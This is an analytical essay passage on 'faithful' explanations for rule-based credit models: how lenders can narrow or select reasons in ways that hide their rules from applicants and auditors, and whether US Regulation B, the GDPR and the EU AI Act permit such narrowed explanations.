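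The lender could remove protected features from the conditions it may add. Any protected feature in a letter would then have to come from a rule, but the auditor would need to know that the lender had done this.

Comparing letters can also mislead the auditor. In an earlier example, a 45-year-old received the explanation "income below 5K, few accounts and renter", while the 19-year-old's letter included his age. She might conclude that the lender has one standard for the young and another for the middle-aged, though it applied R1 to both. Decisions are a better guide here than explanations. If the lender refused a 21-year-old with an income of 4K, a job and no missed payments, that single refusal would be strong evidence that it does not apply the rival's rule.

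Even a correct finding would have limits, because Darwiche and Hirth's definition concerns only whether a decision depends on a protected feature. The fictitious lender is unbiased in this sense, but it refuses 60% of applicants aged 20 or under and 32% of the others.

### Choosing which reason to name

A college can give a true, minimal reason for admitting Lisa by naming her good grades and exam result. Nobody could tell from that reason that the classifier favours people from rich hometowns. A lender can make the same choice under Definition 1, because the lender has to name only one of the rules that an applicant satisfies.

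Suppose the lender had a fourth rule, R4, which denies renters aged 20 or under. Suppose also that R4 matches 40 past applicants, of whom 30 also match R1 and ten match no other rule. The lender can tell the 30 that their income is below 5K. The decisions to deny them are unbiased by Darwiche and Hirth's definition, because R1 would have denied them at any age. But the letters omit the other reason for denial, that the applicant is a renter aged 20 or under, which would have proved the model biased.

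The lender can't hide R4 from the remaining ten in this way, because a faithful explanation must include every condition of a satisfied rule. If the lender sends full-rule explanations, an auditor who reads five of these 40 people's letters at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one that names R4. Narrowing makes that letter harder to interpret. The letter to one of the ten might say that the lender refused her because she rents, has few accounts, is at most 20 and has an income below 8K. The auditor would see the age condition but couldn't tell whether it came from a rule.

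### Explanations that suit the explainer

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how much an explanation can influence trust when its maker chooses which features to show. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated if-then rules to explain it. They designed the program that generated the rules to leave out race and gender, include features that experts would want to see, such as prior jail time and failures to appear in court, and match the classifier's predictions as closely as possible.

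Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier's own rules. Their trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in what they saw. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it matches all of a model's predictions. The explanation can use other features in place of race if they correlate closely enough with it.

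Definition 1 prevents the omission that was so effective in this experiment. If a rule tests race, every faithful explanation based on that rule has to mention race. This is an advantage over explanations that only imitate a model's predictions. But the definition doesn't stop an explainer from inserting features that look respectable. A lender can add "few accounts" to any rule if it is true of the applicant, which may make the rule seem more like sound credit assessment than it is. Lakkaraju and Bastani omitted some features and inserted others at the same time, so their study doesn't show how effective the insertions alone would be.

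Other researchers have studied explainers with a stake in what people believe. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for a discriminatory reason and then gives them an acceptable one. They prove that a customer can't detect such a lie from a single explanation, and find that checking several explanations for inconsistencies is also unlikely to reveal it. Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the giver and the receiver of an explanation often have opposing interests. Methods that explain a black box's decisions afterwards leave many choices open, so the giver can pick the explanation that suits it.

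A lender that follows Definition 1 has less freedom than the bouncer, since it can't invent a reason. Cryptographic proofs like those Yadav and colleagues built could in principle show that the lender followed the definition. But the lender could produce such a proof for any faithful explanation, including the one most convenient for it.

Full-rule explanations also allow selection, as Zhong and colleagues could reply. Without adding any conditions, the lender can choose between R1 and R2 when it writes to the unemployed woman, and it could hide R4 from 30 people. A ban on added conditions would therefore not make explanations neutral. But adding conditions gives the lender far more to choose from. The employed man satisfies only one rule, so he has only one full-rule explanation. If 20 other conditions are true of him and the lender may add up to three, it can choose among 1,351 faithful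 explanations, all but one of which contain a condition that his rule doesn't have.

### Marking idle conditions and giving auditors more

The most direct remedy for the applicant would be to mark the idle conditions, for example with one of Darwiche and Hirth's "even if" statements. The employed man would then know that waiting until he is 21 won't help. But a lender that marks every idle condition in effect reveals its rule, so the added conditions no longer conceal it. The general notice that some of the listed facts may not have mattered keeps the rule secret, but he has to guess which ones.

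The lender could give an auditor minimal reasons in confidence and still send narrowed explanations to the public. A protected feature in one of these minimal reasons would prove that the model uses it. But the auditor would need all the sufficient reasons for a decision, because a single one might leave out a protected feature that appears in another. Darwiche and Hirth give a method that computes the complete reason in time proportional to the size of the model, provided that the model is already in the form of a suitable logical circuit. This holds even when a decision has an enormous number of sufficient reasons.

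The complete reason gives her another test. She sets the protected feature to true and then to false, and checks whether what remains of the formula differs. The complete reason for admitting Lisa is:

(good grades AND passed the exam) OR (good grades AND rich hometown)

If we set "rich hometown" to true, this reduces to "good grades". If we set it to false, it reduces to "good grades and passed the exam". The results differ, so the classifier is biased, even though the decision about Lisa was not. If the results are the same for one applicant, the classifier may still be biased in a decision about somebody else.

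Direct access to the model would let the auditor look for rules like R4 without waiting for a letter that names them. She could also submit pairs of applications that differ only in age. But reading the rules alone could mislead her. If the lender had split R1 into one rule for people aged 20 or under and another for older people, both would contain an age condition, although age never changes a decision. Before accusing the lender of using age, she would have to remove the age condition from each rule and check whether the model then refused anyone it had previously accepted.

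## Do laws that require reasons accept a narrowed explanation?

The case for faithful explanations is partly legal. Zhong and colleagues cite American credit law and European data protection law, which require explanations for high-stakes decisions, and infer that an explanation must reveal the reasoning a model actually used. The explanation "income below 5K and age at most 20" is doubtful by that standard, even though it satisfies Definition 1, so we need to compare it with the legal texts.

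### What an American lender has to state

The American duty to give reasons comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the Act through Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that turns down a completed consumer application normally has 30 days to send a written notice. The notice must either give specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them. The lender can't just write that she failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

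The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors scored in that system, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

A decision set probably counts as a credit scoring system, even though it awards no points. The regulation's definition, which Lexaris reproduces, covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness "mechanically" from key attributes of the applicant. A program that checks applicants against R1, R2 and R3 does this.

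However, the interpretation does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also does not require a particular number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

### The added condition

Suppose the fictitious lender operated in the United States and sent the employed 19-year-old a letter saying it denied him because his income is below 5K and he is at most 20. The lender didn't consider or score his age when it decided. The accuracy requirement concerns the factors behind his denial, so the letter seems to fail it, even though both facts are true of him and the lender denies everyone who shares them.

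The lender could argue, weakly, that it did consider his age when it searched for conditions to add to the letter. By then it had already decided to refuse him, and for a scoring system the interpretation refers to factors "actually scored in the system".

Regulation B's sample forms support the same conclusion. One of them, which the CFPB publishes in an appendix, lists common reasons for the lender to tick, such as an insufficient number of credit references. According to the instructions, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender can't tick the closest reason if that isn't the factor it used. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be too broad. If a lender can't replace a factor with a similar one, it presumably can't add one it never used.

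The narrowed explanation does satisfy one relevant comment. When a lender denies credit because of a factor that leads to automatic denial, such as a declaration of bankruptcy, the CFPB requires the lender to disclose that factor. R1 works like this, and the narrowed explanation discloses the income condition, but mixes it with another condition that had no effect.

An explanation could also include too many conditions. With seven added conditions, the highest limit Zhong and colleagues tested, an explanation based on R1 or R2 would name eight or nine facts. The regulation doesn't forbid this, but the CFPB thinks applicants can't use that many.

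American law also lets the lender protect R1 by giving "income" as the principal reason, without stating the threshold. This is accurate, and it doesn't tell an outsider the 5K threshold or what happens to any other applicant. The narrowed explanation reveals both the threshold and the outcomes of 40 past applicants. "Income" is less useful to an applicant who wants to know how far short he fell, but it doesn't suggest that his age mattered. Definition 1 excludes this explanation because it doesn't state the condition in R1.

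### The missing reason

The unemployed 19-year-old satisfies both R1 and R2, and the lender wants to mention only R1. Whether it may do so depends on what counts as a principal reason, which the interpretation doesn't define.

The applicant has a good argument that both rules count as reasons for the denial. Either would have been enough to deny her, and nothing in the model makes one more important than the other. The two rules involve only three factors (income, employment and savings), so the lender can't object that a complete list would be too long.

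The lender's best reply depends on how its program runs. If the program checks R1 first and stops when it finds a match, it never considers her employment or savings. Naming them could conflict with the requirement to report factors "actually considered". Similarly, under the interpretation, if a lender uses a scoring system followed by a human assessment and the scoring system alone leads to denial, the reasons must come from the scoring system. However, this comment concerns two stages of evaluation, and the CFPB does not apply it to two rules within one model.

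If the program checks all three rules every time, this reply isn't available, and leaving out R2 is harder to defend. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice telling the applicant that there may be other reasons. But a lender has to disclose the principal reasons, and this notice doesn't identify the others.

The table compares four possible letters to the unemployed 19-year-old, assuming that the program checks every rule.

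| Reason in the letter | Faithful under Definition 1 | Names only factors considered | Names every factor in R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | no | yes | no |
| income below 5K | yes | yes | no |
| income below 5K and age at most 20 | yes | no | no |
| income, employment and savings | no | yes | yes |

The last letter fits the regulation best, although it is unfaithful under Definition 1 because it lists factors instead of conditions. It gives no thresholds and doesn't show how the factors combine. The regulation is stricter than Definition 1 about which factors a letter lists, but more lenient about how much detail the letter gives on each one.

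No court appears to have decided whether a narrowed explanation violates Regulation B, or whether a lender must name every rule that would have led to denial on its own. The regulation's text is fairly clear about the added condition but less clear about the missing reason.

### Could the lender adopt the split model?

As in the rule-splitting argument, the lender might get around the accuracy requirement by replacing R1 with R1a, for people aged 20 or under, and R1b, for everyone older. Its program would then check age, so a letter quoting R1a would describe a check that took place. Age would be a factor the lender had considered, but it would still be odd to call it a principal reason when it changes no decision.

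This solution creates a new problem, because Regulation B restricts the use of age. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not take age into account when it evaluates creditworthiness, apart from a few exceptions. Two of them could matter here:

- A credit scoring system that is "empirically derived" and statistically sound may use age to predict creditworthiness, as long as it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over.
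- In any other system, which the regulation calls judgmental, a lender may consider age only to assess some other relevant fact, such as whether a short employment history is normal for someone so young.

A decision set that an algorithm learned from past loans might qualify for the first exception. Rules that a manager wrote down from experience probably would not, even if a computer applied them. In a judgmental system, a lender is not allowed to base its decision on age.

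Even a learned decision set might not qualify for the exception after the split. The exception allows age as a "predictive variable", but age predicts nothing in R1a and R1b because the lender denies everyone with a low income, whatever their age. The lender added the age condition to protect its model, not to predict who will repay.

A comment about scorecards split by age gives the lender a better argument. Some lenders use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. The CFPB does not consider such a system to score age, because the second card covers a wide range of ages that includes the elderly. R1a and R1b divide applicants in much the same way, so the lender could argue that its rewritten model doesn't score age either.

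But this argument could defeat the purpose of the split. If the model doesn't score age, the lender shouldn't name age in a letter that may mention only factors the model scored. The lender might try to treat age as scored for one purpose and unscored for the other, because the comment was written to protect elderly applicants and the CFPB doesn't extend it to letters giving reasons, but that position would be awkward to defend.

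Splitting R1 on "few accounts" or "renter" would avoid the restriction on age, but other conditions would cause more trouble. A lender may not consider race, religion or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, which the regulation defines to include all of an applicant's dealings with the lender about her application. If the lender added "woman" to an explanation because that condition excluded many past applicants, it would arguably be considering the applicant's sex, even though its model does not use sex. At a minimum, a lender using FaithfulDefense should remove such conditions from the list before the search starts.

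### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, said in 2022 that applicants have a right to a specific explanation even if the company uses an algorithm it doesn't understand (quoted by Zhong and colleagues). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the agency's position: a lender cannot excuse a failure to comply by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Circular 2023-03 covers the proper use of the sample forms.

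According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. But the requirements that the narrowed explanation appears to break are in Regulation B and its official interpretation, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal didn't affect either of them. A lender therefore still has to name the factors it actually considered.

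A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed what an auditor can do with the reasons. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), it removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results. The fictitious lender denies 60% of applicants aged 20 or under and 32% of the others, but under the amended regulation this difference alone does not establish discrimination. An auditor would have to show that the lender treats people differently because of their age, or that it intentionally uses another factor as a proxy for age.

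The rule kept the duty to give reasons, and those reasons now matter more as evidence of what a lender uses. If a letter mentions age but the model ignores it, the auditor could suspect the wrong lender. *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B*, published by Mondaq, reports that the new rule expressly protects lenders that collect applicants' ages, so merely holding that information isn't the problem.

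State law may make narrowing harder. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. If this law applied to the fictitious lender, the list would include income but not age. An applicant could compare the list with his narrowed explanation and see that his age had played no part. The lender would have to drop the age condition from the explanation or make its program check age.

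### How one bank proposed to choose reasons

Lenders that use complicated models have to decide which of many factors to name. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed for this. The bank later applied to patent it.

The method starts with an approved reference profile and replaces its facts with the rejected applicant's, one factor at a time, recording how much each replacement changes the score. Because the change can depend on the order of replacement, the method averages each factor's changes over every possible order. These averages are called Shapley values, and the letter lists the factors with the largest ones.

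The fictitious lender's model is small enough that we can work this out by hand, scoring denial as 1 and approval as 0. We start with an approved applicant who has a job, a good income and ample savings, and change these facts one at a time to those of the unemployed 19-year-old. The three changes can occur in six orders. The change in income turns approval into denial in four of them, the change in employment in one, and the change in savings in one.

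| Factor | Share of the denial |
|---|---|
| income | 4/6, or 67% |
| employment | 1/6, or 17% |
| savings | 1/6, or 17% |
| age | 0 |

A letter with one reason would name income, and a letter with three would name every factor in R1 and R2. The method assigns nothing to age because changing it never affects the decision, so the method gives the lender no grounds for naming age.

Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the law and its purposes justify the method's choices, beginning with the reference profile. The bank's researchers used a favourable profile in their example, with each feature at the 75th percentile, although their method also allows profiles closer to the borderline. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a borderline profile because an applicant wants to know why she fell short of approval, and approval doesn't require an excellent record. The official interpretation supports this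 preference, since one of its two sample methods compares an applicant with people who only just passed.

The second choice, how to divide responsibility between factors that act together, is harder to settle. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a letter with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had the wrong figure for her credit use, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

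Choosing factors by changing each one alone and seeing whether the decision changes doesn't always work either. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither counts as a reason under this test. No single change would get the unemployed 19-year-old her loan, so the lender would have no reasons to list in its letter.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law supports using a reference profile close to the standard for approval but does not settle how to treat combined effects. Their case study doesn't directly address narrowed explanations, but they identify two purposes for these letters, and both are reasons not to add conditions. The letters are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the real basis of their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors and improve their position.

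### The European right to an explanation

The right of access in Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the customer understand which data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

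An added condition fits this standard poorly. If the lender names the 19-year-old's age, he will wrongly think the lender used it to decide. The lender does not have to disclose its whole model, but what it discloses should describe the procedure it applied.

The Court also suggested that a company could adequately explain a decision by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It could tell the employed 19-year-old, for example, that he would have got the loan with an income of 5K. Zhong and colleagues leave such advice out of FaithfulDefense and argue that the law doesn't require it. The judgment doesn't make it compulsory, but the Court's example is the kind of information that a narrowed explanation is designed to hide.

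It is less clear whether the lender may name only one of two reasons. The Court did not consider a model in which several rules independently lead to the same decision. But if the lender told the unemployed 19-year-old only about her income, she would wrongly conclude that raising it would be enough, so the lender would have poorly explained how her data led to the result.

### Who weighs a trade secret

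The Court accepted that companies may have trade secrets to protect. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much she may see. This has to be done case by case, and national law can't set a general rule denying access when a trade secret is involved.

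This differs from what Zhong and colleagues propose. A lender that uses FaithfulDefense decides for itself how much to conceal, and the applicant doesn't find out that anything was concealed. Under the judgment, the lender would show R1 to the authority, which might order full disclosure or allow a more general explanation. The authority could perhaps approve a carefully worded narrowed statement, such as one that describes whom the lender refuses without presenting age as a reason. No court appears to have considered this option.

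Regulation B contains no comparable procedure. Its provisions on reasons have no exception for trade secrets, but an American lender has less need for one because it can name a factor without explaining how that factor affected the decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds a separate right for people affected by certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. Article 86 entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR would often take priority when the decision is fully automated. Article 86 could matter more when a loan officer makes the final decision after reading the model's output.

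Age is not a main element of a decision if it could not have changed the outcome, so an added condition seems no easier to justify here than under the GDPR. It is debatable whether both R1 and R2 would be main elements of the unemployed 19-year-old's denial.

The Act may also not apply to the fictitious lender at all. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, while a decision set that an algorithm learned from data would probably count as AI. Two lenders with identical rules could therefore have different duties if people wrote one lender's rules and an algorithm learned the other's.

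Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 Omnibus amended the Act and may have changed that date.
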